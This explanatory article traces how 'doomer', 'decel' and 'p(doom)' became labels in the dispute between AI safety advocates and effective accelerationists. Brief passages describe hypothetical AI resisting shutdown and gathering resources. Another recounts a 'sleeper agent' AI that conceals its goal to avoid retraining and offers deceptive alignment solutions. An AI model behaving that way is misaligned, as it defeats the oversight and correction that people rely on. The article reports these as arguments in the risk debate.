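# "Decel" and "doomer" as labels for AI safety advocates: origins, spread and responses

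## AI safety advocates and effective accelerationists in 2022

"Doomer" and "decel" are mostly hostile words for people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic or who want companies to develop it more slowly. A doomer supposedly expects AI to cause a catastrophe, while a decel, short for "decelerationist", wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance more slowly. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of a public audio discussion on Twitter, a speaker named Amjad complains that "the problem is the decels", who in his view stop information from flowing freely. The philosopher Émile Torres, who has no sympathy with Amjad's side, also used "doomer" that year. Torres's article in Truthdig, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had called for a ban on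 it, among the "prominent AI doomers".

The labels came from a dispute between two groups that few outsiders had heard of in 2022. AI safety advocates feared that people would lose control of advanced AI. Effective accelerationists, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), wanted people to build technology, especially AI, as fast as possible and with little regulation. In a New York Times article excerpted in New Savanna (2023), the journalist Kevin Roose wrote that the accelerationists bonded partly over "shared scorn" for decels and doomers. According to Roose, the two words referred to regulators as well as people worried about safety.

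### What AI safety advocates feared

AI safety advocates work or campaign to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In 2022, their main fear was that companies would build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, and that those systems would have goals different from human goals. They were less worried about that year's chatbots and image generators.

AI safety advocates argue roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training, so the system may end up with a slightly wrong one. Most goals are easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach after being shut down, so a capable system has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal is. The standard example is a machine that is given the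 job of making paperclips and, without any malice, turns the whole world into paperclips. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people switch it off, find the fault and try again, but they may not be able to do this with a system that plans better than they do.

AI safety advocates call their remedy for the dangers of AI "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue goals that people would endorse. Torres, a severe critic of the field, says its members picture a race between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable. On this view, if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, arrives before anyone has solved alignment, it will kill everyone "by default". Because alignment research was behind, many advocates concluded that capabilities research had to slow down, and some asked for a pause.

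Many AI safety advocates thought the bad outcome likely enough to spend a career on, but not certain. Years later, when AI systems were far more capable, even alarming estimates were still well short of certainty. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes an alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

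AI safety advocates were trying to reduce "existential risk", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some advocates were longtermists, who hold that most of the people who could ever live will live in the far future, so extinction now would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive. One can fear extinction without being a longtermist, but longtermism explains why people whose declared aim was to do as much good as possible worked on a danger that most of the public in 2022 knew only from films.

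### Effective altruists, rationalists and enthusiasts for technology

Two communities supplied many of the field's early members. One was the rationalists, who gathered online to practise clear reasoning and avoid cognitive bias. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, and a year later he and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, which led to the forum LessWrong. Many of the arguments about AI risk took shape there.

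Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to do the most good with evidence and reasoning. It formed around 2009, and Torres notes that it focused entirely on global poverty at first. It later took up animal welfare and the long-term future, and over time most of its leading figures and grantmakers shifted towards the long-term future, including AI. EA thus became a major source of money and people for AI safety, though many effective altruists kept working on malaria or factory farming and had little interest in AGI. Rationalists also disagreed about AI risk. Hanson, for example, spent years arguing with Yudkowsky about whether a sudden AI catastrophe was plausible. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people outside both communities began to worry about AI too. The New Atlantis cites Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who had become known for criticising social media.

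Many early AI safety advocates had high hopes for technology, although the label "decelerationist" suggests somebody who dislikes it. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research as too dangerous. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes how Bostrom and Yudkowsky rejected that proposal. They were transhumanists, who hoped that technology would let people outgrow the limits of human biology, and they planned to build superintelligent AI and get it right. Yudkowsky looked forward to a "glorious transhumanist future". Under Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, never developing the technology that leads to such a future would count as one.

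Torres concludes from this history that the field's traditional aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist", since they allow for posthuman successors to take humanity's place. That conclusion depends on counting such a succession as extinction even where people chose it, and an advocate could accept nearly all of the history but reject the word. The history does show that the disagreement over technology was narrow at first. An advocate in 2022 might well have wanted faster progress in medicine, energy and spaceflight, and slower progress only in AI. For those who wanted a pause, "decelerationist" was a literally accurate description of their position on AI.

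### AI ethics critics

A third group, AI ethics critics, disliked both of the others. These researchers and activists are concerned mainly with harms AI already does, such as biased algorithms, surveillance, exploitation of workers, disinformation and environmental damage. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher and one of the best-known critics, called e/acc's members "absolutely bonkers" when the movement was announced in 2022, but she was not an ally of the AI safety advocates either. She and Torres grouped effective altruism, rationalism and several related outlooks into one bundle of ideologies, and Torres later added e/acc as a variant. Torres wrote in Truthdig that on a map of ideologies five feet across, effective altruism and accelerationism would be about an inch apart, with AI ethics some three feet from both.

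That map has a point of view, and an AI safety advocate would hardly accept that an inch separates people who expect a technology to save the world from people who think it may end it. On the distance to AI ethics there is less to dispute. Many of the critics think talk of extinction does harm in itself. The case that Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes is that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves data centres and AI weapons out of the picture while executives get rich. Others suspect advertising, since a product that might destroy the world must be a powerful one. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why activists against existential risk and protesters against data centres had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. (Wennerberg himself takes the researchers to mean what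 they say.)

Journalists were still distinguishing between these camps in late 2026. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) presented the field as a range of competing voices instead of two sides. When prominent people signed a joint statement against Anthropic that November, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) treated it as surprising that accelerationists, "safetyists", effective altruists and ethicists could agree on anything.

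### The start of effective accelerationism

E/acc began in late-night conversations on Twitter. Its best-known founder, who called himself Beff Jezos (a spoonerism of Jeff Bezos), gave this account in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024). In 2021 he was working on a secretive project at Google X, the company's research laboratory, and felt isolated, so he started joining Twitter audio rooms at three in the morning to meet people. The mood was bleak in the second year of the pandemic, and he and his new friends decided that the bleakness was a cultural problem they could fight with a culture of their own. Another founder, Bayeslord, remembered rooms of five or ten people, perhaps twenty.

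They also bonded over a dislike of EA and AI safety. Bayeslord disliked them because he feared concentrated power. He had read a 2019 paper by Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation, and took it to recommend worldwide surveillance and a world government as necessary for survival. He admitted this was a loose paraphrase, but he saw effective altruists gaining money and political influence, and he did not want to live in a panopticon. AI safety advocates who favoured strong government controls had to answer some version of that worry.

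In May 2022 Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter, and a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors set out the idea. He later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". Accounts of the newsletter differ somewhat. A follow-up that July credits "the original post by Swarthy", while Jezos has described a first post on his own Substack account, which he could no longer get into. The name was a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA). Jezos explained that EA was popular and the group decided to "troll them a bit". He thought a member called Zesty had come up with the name.

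The other half of the name, accelerationism, goes back to Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, who treated capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that would leave human beings behind. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes a talk called "Meltdown", in which Land told a story that begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity". The founders of e/acc adopted the phrase and treated the singularity as something to speed up. They also adopted Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but not his gloom, and some older accelerationists thought the result rather tame. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls it "a centrist accelerationism", and the startup investor Garry Tan, a supporter, described himself as a moderate Democrat and a centrist.

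The July 2022 follow-up, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Jezos and a colleague, contains the fullest early statement of the group's beliefs. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to fall into arrangements that are good at capturing and using up energy. Life is described as one such arrangement, and intelligence as a faster way of doing this. In the paper's account, companies and states are larger organisms made up of many minds, and a market allocates resources to whichever of them are useful to civilisation as a whole.

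The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Jezos and his colleague apply this theorem to society. They argue that regulators reduce variety to make things controllable, and rely on models far too simple for the system they are trying to steer. In their view, a society that regulates heavily therefore adapts more slowly and eventually falls behind. They would let the free market find uses for new technologies. Their larger goal is a civilisation that spreads beyond the Earth and uses ever more energy, and they do not insist that its members be biological.

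Torres objects that England's theory is speculative, that England never extended it to economics, and that the whole argument moves from what the universe does to what people ought to do. The last objection seems decisive against the argument from physics. A reader made the same point in a comment on the post, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger organisms. The argument from Fisher is weak for a different reason. His theorem is about heritable differences among living things, and it extends to companies and laws only by analogy. The case for markets does not depend on either argument, because it can rest on the old and serious point that people in authority know too little to plan a complex economy.

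E/acc and AI safety advocates disagreed mainly about the risks of AI. Torres quotes Jezos as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". If he is right, rules meant to prevent one achieve nothing except delay. Accelerationists also argued that even if one AGI turned out dangerous, a thousand good ones in many hands could hold it in check, so developers should publish their models openly. This helps only if somebody knows how to make the thousand good, which AI safety advocates considered an unsolved problem. Jezos answered that corporations are already smarter than any individual, and people keep them in line through trade. But corporations depend on human employees, who can quit or go to the police, so the comparison may not hold for a system that needs no staff.

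The two sides agreed on some points. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc had nothing against alignment work, which he called "reliability engineering", and Jezos has said that EA and e/acc agree on quite a few things. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter writes that the movement recalls the old extropian mailing lists, where transhumanists had discussed nanotechnology, mind uploading and the settlement of space. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson had also written for those lists.

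For its first year and a half, e/acc had no public face, but it grew and attracted prominent admirers such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Roose's *The Automation Race* opens with a November 2023 e/acc party that filled a three-storey San Francisco nightclub with hundreds of people. The following month, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran Extropic, a startup developing AI hardware. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reported that few people had known this before. Verdon confirmed his identity and began giving interviews under his own name.

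## How "doomer" came to mean a person who fears AI

The word "doomer" is much older than effective accelerationism, though people sometimes credit that movement with inventing it. Its use for people who fear AI also seems to have begun outside the movement, partly among AI safety advocates. Effective accelerationists did a lot to make it a common insult in arguments about AI.

### Oil, climate and a cartoon

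By 2008, people on internet forums were using "doomer" for those who thought oil would soon run short and industrial society would collapse without it. In *Meet The Doomers*, Bull (2009) shared a Toronto Star story about two survivalists who were preparing for the collapse. The Star's reporter counted the writers James Howard Kunstler and Matt Savinar among the "high priests of the doomer set". They expected fuel shortages, urban violence and financial chaos to make life much like it was in the eighteenth century.

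Oil doomers made predictions that other people could check. *395. OIL BULL FALTERING?* (2009), a post on the blog Peak Oil Debunked, recalled that during the price boom many doomers had said both that the economy was dying and that oil would keep getting more expensive. A dying economy burns less oil, so the two claims could not both be right. The price collapsed in the second half of 2008.

Some people called themselves doomers. An oil doomer expected a collapse but was not necessarily miserable about it. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website that told readers to eat lower on the food chain, refit their houses and think about not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers, recommended a positive attitude.

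"Doomer" became associated with despair through arguments about climate change. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that nobody could now prevent a climate catastrophe, and the debate over his essay brought the word to readers outside peak-oil forums. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, told people in a self-published paper to prepare for an unavoidable breakdown of civilisation. Readers had downloaded it more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann called the paper pseudo-scientific and warned that its message would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change.

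Mann thought climate change was a grave danger, and he used "doomer" for people who agreed but had given up on stopping it. In arguments about AI, by contrast, most people who use the word as a reproach think the danger is small or imaginary, and the people they reproach are usually trying to do something about it.

In September 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan began posting a new version of Wojak, a simple line drawing of a sad bald man. They gave him a dark beanie and a cigarette and named him the Doomer, on the pattern of "boomer". The character was in his twenties and had given up on friends, romance and effort in general because he thought the world was ending, whether from climate change, oil or opioids. A "doomer girl" followed in January 2020, and during the Covid lockdowns playlists of gloomy, slowed-down music with the Doomer's picture on them became popular on YouTube.

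The Doomer had a cheerful opposite called the Bloomer, who had come through his despair and learned to enjoy life. The two cartoons differ in temperament, and neither makes a testable claim about the world. A critic of an oil doomer had to say something about oil, but after 2018 people could call someone a doomer and mean only that he was depressive. *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, a post by the LessWrong writer Ruby, points out that the rhyme with "boomer" also helped make the word a put-down.

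All these meanings stayed in use. In *Don't be a doomer*, the economics blogger Noah Smith described an internet subculture with its own music and a newsletter called OK Doomer. He listed its main subjects as Covid (which some doomers thought would turn out to be a slow killer like HIV), climate change, environmental destruction and capitalism, but not AI.

### The earliest uses about AI

People who wrote about existential risk knew the word "doomer" before they applied it to AI. *The Meta-LessWrong Doomsday Argument (MLWDA) predicts long AI timelines* (2025) quotes a 2018 text by Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global risks, that refers to "DA-Doomers", meaning people who thought about the doomsday argument. This statistical argument, which is not specific to AI, estimates how long humanity will last by assuming that we live at a typical point in its history.

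The earliest use found for AI risk appears on LessWrong in the spring of 2022, when the mood there was very dark. On April Fools' Day Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Since survival was "unattainable", he proposed that people work on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers argued about how far he was joking. (Not very far, to judge by what he said over the following year.)

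Apparently in the same month, a LessWrong user started a thread titled *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*. One commenter thought the sceptics were right but had lost interest because their position was boring, leaving the debate to people with longer and more exciting arguments. The commenter blamed those arguments for "the negative reputation of doomerism", but added that dismissing the whole category would still be a mistake.

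The commenter did not explain "doomerism" and expected readers to know the word and its negative connotation, so this was almost certainly not the first time anyone had used it about AI. It is hard to classify the commenter as a community insider or a critic, because they participated in LessWrong but thought the forum accepted claims of doom too easily.

Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, about a month after that thread began, though the comment may be somewhat later than the thread. The founders of e/acc had been talking to one another since the year before, so one of them may have complained about "AI doomers" before anybody wrote the words on LessWrong. But e/acc can't have invented the word "doomer" or given it its bad reputation, because by then it was already an insult in arguments about oil and climate. Several people who disliked predictions of an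 AI catastrophe probably borrowed it independently in 2022.

Insiders had a use for such a word because they disagreed about how bad things were. "Death with Dignity" prompted an effective altruist to publish *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argued that Yudkowsky had held a series of dramatic, confident beliefs about technology, and that the older ones had turned out to be wrong. A person can share the writer's objection to Yudkowsky's confidence and still think that AI is very dangerous.

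By March 2023, insiders were using "doomer" quite calmly. On the 13th Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists, published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. The title treats being a doomer as a matter of degree and implies that Alexander was one to a fair extent, since he thought there was roughly a one in three chance that AI would kill everyone. Later in the post, he mentions discussing his argument with "the doomers", as if he were not one of them. He evidently found both uses natural and seems to have meant neither as an insult.

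Critics were using the word in public by the following month. By then Yudkowsky had given long podcast interviews and made his call for a ban. A newsletter post of 9 April, *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023), said that ChatGPT's critics, whom it called "AI doomers", were getting louder. It named Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru as leaders of the "AI alignment community", though the two did not see themselves as part of one community. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that respectable newspapers were spreading a panic once confined to tabloids.

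Haldar's *AI doomers will doom us* made a more serious complaint about Yudkowsky's statement that governments should be willing to bomb data centres to enforce a ban on AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Haldar argued that this would put humanity in real danger now to avoid a theoretical danger later. This argument is strong if an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but much weaker if, as Yudkowsky thought, extinction is nearly certain without a ban and some people would survive a nuclear war. Which of them is right depends largely on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people who argued about AI called "p(doom)".

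"Doomer" entered discussions of AI as both a hostile label and a friendly or neutral one. The friendly or neutral use lasted in some circles but was less common. Ruby had the impression that outsiders used the word far more often than the people it described, although people who mostly spend time with others who share their opinion may not need a name for it.

### p(doom)

This number is called "p(doom)", where p stands for probability. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, an entry on a website where volunteers and specialists explain AI risk, defines it as a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The estimate expresses the person's confidence rather than a measured frequency, much as a voter might give a candidate a 20% chance before an election. Although "doomed" suggests that nothing can be done, someone with a p(doom) of 20% thinks there is an 80%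 chance that AI won't cause such a catastrophe.

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the expression "p(doom)", in a May 2009 LessWrong comment asking why people had overestimated it so consistently. He meant doom in general, and his examples were the Doomsday Clock, which had stood near midnight for half a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given civilisation even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Tyler suspected that people made such forecasts because frightening claims attract attention. For years afterwards p(doom) remained shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers, who came to use it for doom from AI. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

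Two people can give the same figure and mean quite different things by it. Isaac King listed some of the possibilities in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. The number might be the chance that AI kills us within ten years, or within two hundred. It might also be the chance that we die if someone builds AGI, which leaves out the question of whether anyone will. Roughly, the overall probability of a catastrophe by some date is

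P(catastrophe) = P(AGI by that date) × P(catastrophe, given AGI by that date).

Suppose two researchers both think AGI would bring a 40% chance of catastrophe, but one puts the chance of AGI arriving this century at 90% and the other at 20%. Their estimates of the chance of an AGI catastrophe this century are then 36% and 8%. The first researcher sounds far gloomier, though they agree about how dangerous AGI would be.

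"Doom" is also vague. *Taboo P(doom)* separates human extinction from a future in which people survive but have lost control to AI. A single P(doom) figure covers both outcomes, though preventing them might require different measures. One reader of the post blamed this ambiguity on Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes both.

A person's p(doom) also depends on several separate judgements, and Alexander's essay sets out his. He expected that before anyone built an AI able to kill everyone, there would be many weaker systems about as clever as the greatest human scientists. People could put millions of these to work on alignment and defences. He therefore asked whether helpers good enough to stop the deadly system would come before it, and he thought they would.

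The pessimists he talked to replied that the helpers might be what he calls sleeper agents. In his example, a company trains an AI to bake cakes, but a flaw in the training makes it want a peculiar crystal of sugar and fat that cake resembles. It is clever enough to know that people would retrain it if it made crystals, so it bakes excellent cakes and waits for an opportunity. If people asked a system like that to solve alignment, it could give them a convincing but wrong solution.

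Alexander thought the disagreement came down to six questions: how single-minded the intermediate systems will be, whether they would rather make deals with people or with one another, whether checking a solution to alignment is much easier than finding one, whether superweapons are easy to invent, whether progress will be gradual, and how people would react if they caught a few sleeper agents. Someone who changed their mind on two or three of these could move from Alexander's estimate of one in three to near certainty without becoming a gloomier person.

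Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), though many people think he invented it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his complaint that he spent two decades trying to stop people at parties from swapping made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, only for them to start swapping p(doom) instead. He would rather ask people for the minimum governments would have to do to prevent extinction. The answer tells you more about how someone thinks the danger works, but it takes a paragraph, while a percentage fits in a tweet.

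### From a number to a type of person

AISafety.info notes that people with a high p(doom) are sometimes called doomers, but people never agreed on what counted as high. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, an insider's overview, uses "Doomer" as the name of a camp whose members often put the risk above 95% and want all advanced AI research to stop until someone has solved alignment. Ruby had assumed the threshold was about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and found that they understood the word differently. According to *Varieties of Doom*, an essay by a writer much more favourable to AI development, people had at some point decided that 10% was enough.

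In some disagreements, both sides gave estimates of the risk from AI that most of the public would consider alarming. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed with "AI doomers" because the commenter put the risk at about 1%, rather than 10% or more than 50%. The commenter said that AI was still an issue at 1%.

The argument for the low threshold of 10% is that a one in ten chance of a technology killing everyone is already bad enough to settle what you should do, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 10% or 60%. *Varieties of Doom* rejects this. It argues that someone in 1900 who saw a 20% chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect could reasonably have refused to ban every machine that gives off carbon dioxide, or to keep all such machines in state facilities, and an opponent could still have accused them of playing Russian roulette with the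 whole world. Its writer, who used to give 12% in private, stopped giving a figure in public to avoid that kind of accusation.

The comparison with climate change shows that a probability cannot settle a policy without considering the policy's drawbacks and whether it would work. It is less helpful as a guide to AI. The climate warms over decades, and people can change course as they learn more, whereas AI safety advocates fear a failure that leaves no second chance. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI is like that, and a p(doom) estimate does not resolve it.

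Ruby also noticed that the label turned an estimate into an identity. Someone who says "Given what I know, I think this is 40% likely" can revise that next week, but "I am a doomer" describes a kind of person, which leads people to take sides. Ruby had already heard the other side called "Foomer". In 2018, cartoonists on 4chan had similarly turned pessimism into a character.

### Three meanings of "AI doomer"

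AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get a person called a doomer. The mildest is that extinction from AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifices to prevent it. The next is that extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to avoid. The most extreme is that extinction is inevitable and trying to prevent it is pointless.

The sentence "Maria left her job at an AI company because she is a doomer" can be read in three ways. On the mildest reading, Maria thinks there is a real chance of disaster, perhaps one in ten, and has gone to work on making AI safer. If the speaker means that she thinks disaster is highly probable, she may have left to campaign for a ban that she doesn't expect to get. If the speaker means that she thinks disaster is inevitable, she has left to spend more time with her children while she can. The difference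 matters to a government, which could usefully hire her in the first case, would have to argue with her in the second, and could do nothing with her in the third.

Many people hold the mildest view, including heads of AI companies. In 2023 several of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AISafety.info cites Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as people who think extinction highly probable. The site describes real fatalism about AI as uncommon, though in arguments about climate "doomer" usually means a fatalist.

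Even "Death with Dignity", which says outright that survival is unattainable, advised people to keep working to prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky measured dignity by how much an action improved humanity's odds of survival, however tiny those odds were. A year later he called for an international ban, which a fatalist would have had little reason to do. Still, readers who got no further than the summary understandably took him for a fatalist.

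Because the word is ambiguous, a critic can correctly say that fatalism is useless but then misapply the point to somebody who only wants companies to test their models. AISafety.info has found even looser uses. Some people call anyone who thinks AI will put artists out of work a "doomer", and a few have used the word for the belief that AI is doomed to remain bad at things, which is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky fears.

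Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed more exact names: "AGI-wary" for people with a p(doom) between about 2% and 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for those up to 80% and "AGI-grim" for those above that. The names have not caught on. He had separate terms for what people want done about AGI, since a person's estimate of the risk does not determine that. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may consider that far too high and want a ban, while someone who puts it at 25% may run an AI company, hoping to be more careful than its competitors.

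## How "decel" was coined in effective accelerationist circles

"Decel" is a much newer word than "doomer" and came from a much smaller group. Its originator is unknown, but two documents from the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), written about eight months apart, show roughly when the word caught on among them.

### From "proponents of deceleration" to "decels"

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and a colleague argued against "proponents of deceleration", "AGI alarmists" and "anti-AGI factions of EA". These phrases are unfriendly but more descriptive than insulting, and "factions" limits the criticism to some effective altruists. The post contains neither "decel" nor "doomer".

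On 3 March 2023 Jezos and his co-founder Bayeslord discussed e/acc on Twitter with the investor Marc Andreessen, a speaker called Amjad (apparently Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit) and a few others. In the transcript on diyhpl.us, Jezos complains of a "decel psyop" (a psyop is a military operation to influence people's minds). He describes gifted friends as "doomerpilled" and doesn't want "doomercel people" to control search engines and chatbots. He and Amjad then use "decels" repeatedly. Somebody asks what policies the decels are proposing, but nobody asks what a decel is, so the word must already have been in use among them. Andreessen seems not to have used it in the conversation.

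The transcript isn't verbatim. A listener typed it, evidently in a hurry, marking some speakers only with question marks and leaving gaps where they missed what was said. The listener spelled the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's name "Deleauves" and misspelled the bomber Ted Kaczynski's in several ways. "Decels" is probably right because several speakers repeat it, but "doomercel" occurs only once and could be the listener's spelling of something slightly different. The date is fairly secure, because Amjad mentions that a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) had gone onto BitTorrent that day, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked at the beginning of March.

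This is the earliest use of "decel" found, but there may well be older ones on Twitter, since slang coined in late-night audio rooms leaves little record. The founders may have been saying "decel" before July 2022 and left it out of a post meant to set out principles.

The full word "decelerationist" is older than e/acc. The online dictionary entry *decelerationist* quotes Jason Adams's *Occupy Time*, a 2014 book about the Occupy Wall Street protests. Adams used the word for followers of E. F. Schumacher and Kirkpatrick Sale who wanted to slow technology and the economy through local democracy, and who expected this to make national and global economic structures irrelevant. The founders of e/acc would later accuse "decels" of wanting more central power, the opposite of what Adams's decelerationists wanted.

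### A clipping that sounds like "incel"

"Decel" is an ordinary shortening of "decelerationist", but it also sounds like "incel", short for "involuntary celibate". Men in online forums who are bitter about their lack of sex and relationships call themselves incels, and other people use the word as an insult. Many people assume that whoever coined "decel" intended the resemblance. legost.in's *decel*, an entry based on data from the volunteer dictionary Wiktionary, presents "incel" as an influence on the word or one half of a blend, but gives no evidence. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) doesn't mention incels or mark "decel" as an insult. It defines a decel as someone who thinks AI and other technologies are developing dangerously fast and that people should deliberately slow them down.

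Some evidence suggests that the resemblance was deliberate. By 2022 people could attach the suffix "-cel" to almost anything. MEL Magazine discusses "wordcel", for a person who is good with words and has little to show for it, and its counterpart "numbercel". People often paired the suffix with "-pilled", which came from the same kind of forum and means converted to some outlook. Wiktionary's entry for *-cel* quotes a November 2022 tweet whose writer calls himself and his friends "snoozepilled napcels". Four months later Jezos was using "doomerpilled" and "doomercel".

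"Doomercel" is the better clue, because there is no word "doomerceleration" for it to be clipped from. Jezos was either adding the incel suffix to "doomer" or combining "doomer" with "decel", in which case the word is weak evidence of a link to "incel". Santiago Cortés lists "safetycels" beside "decels" in *E/acc rising*, and that word is harder to explain without the suffix. It shows that people in these circles eventually heard "-cel" as an insulting ending, but they may have done so only after "decel" existed.

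Many people who use "decel" hear an echo of "incel" in it. Whether that echo was the reason for the word is guesswork, since "decel" is also a natural shortening of "decelerationist".

### The argument that slowing down means seeking control

Jezos thought decels were after power. In the March conversation he gave an argument for this, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A civilisation that wants to adapt quickly needs a lot of variety among its companies, cultures and products.
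2. People who want to control a civilisation from the centre have to suppress its variety, because they can't steer what they can't predict.
3. The way to slow a civilisation down is also to suppress its variety.
4. Therefore people who want to slow it down want to control it.

The claim that fast adaptation needs variety comes from Fisher's theorem, and although that is about living things, a simple version does hold for a market. Suppose each company *i* has a share *x*ᵢ of the market and a fixed growth rate *f*ᵢ. Companies that grow fast gain share and the others lose it, so the average growth rate *f̄* rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates:

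d*f̄*/d*t* = Σ *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)² = Var(*f*)

If half the market grows by 2% a year and half by 6%, the average growth rate starts at 4% and rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year. If every company grows by 4%, the average stays at 4%.

This supports Jezos less than it seems. As the faster companies take over, the variance shrinks towards zero, so competition eliminates the variety it depends on unless new kinds of company keep appearing. A regulator who breaks up a monopoly might be adding variety. The formula also describes growth, which a company can achieve by getting its customers addicted.

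A more serious problem is that the formula describes an average, while AI safety advocates fear a single disaster. Suppose a thousand developers each try something different, and each has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody survives. Humanity's chance of surviving all thousand attempts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, no matter how good the average attempt is. Jezos granted that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but thought the greater upside made up for it. He is right about most products, because the maker of a bad one goes bankrupt and everyone else carries on. AI is different only if people couldn't recover from the worst attempt, and accelerationists mostly don't believe that.

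Jezos used the Covid pandemic as an example of the value of variety. China had one policy for the whole country, whereas American states each had their own, and he thought the states therefore found the best balance between caution and growth much sooner. The example fairly illustrates how local experiments let people learn from one another, but it is weak evidence that the results were better, because he counted economic damage and left out the deaths, of which the United States had more than a million.

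The July 2022 post makes a more careful argument about central control than Jezos did in March. It says that attempts at top-down control "often" seek to suppress variance. It also objects that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. These objections are strong against economic planning but weaker against a rule that forbids one outcome and leaves the method open. For example, a government that requires cars to pass a crash test takes some control over carmakers, but they can still choose how to build a car that passes.

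The step from slowness to lack of variety has a logical gap. Even if a society needs variety to go fast, it doesn't follow that a slow society has no variety, or that somebody who wants to slow it down must get rid of the variety first. A tax on computing power, for example, would slow every AI developer down without forbidding any of their designs.

Jezos and Bayeslord, however, were worried less about taxes than about licences for training large models and restrictions on the specialised chips (GPUs) that AI developers need, both ideas they had heard from effective altruists. Few companies make advanced chips, so a government that controlled the supply could decide who was allowed to build AI. Jezos imagined the chipmaker Nvidia selling only to organisations approved by a "priesthood". Bayeslord joked about an algorithm stuck in clinical trials that cost a billion dollars. For policies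 like these, the third step is quite plausible. Licensing would probably reduce the number of developers, and the large companies that could afford the paperwork would remain.

Jezos concluded that deceleration and seeking control are "strongly correlated and they are the same goal". Only one of these claims can be right, because two things must be different to be correlated. Someone could test for a correlation by checking whether people who want a slower pace for AI also want more central power over other things. Jezos instead used "decel" as if the two goals were identical.

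Wanting to slow AI down isn't the same as wanting control, even if slowing it down really would require a great deal of control. A patient who asks for an operation agrees to be cut open, but being cut open isn't what she wants. Similarly, someone can want ten more years for alignment research and see that only governments could enforce the delay, yet dislike the powers they would need. You could tell this person from someone who wants control for its own sake by asking what would change their mind. If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, the person who wanted time for research would have no further reason to hold AI back, while the person who wanted control would have to find a new one.

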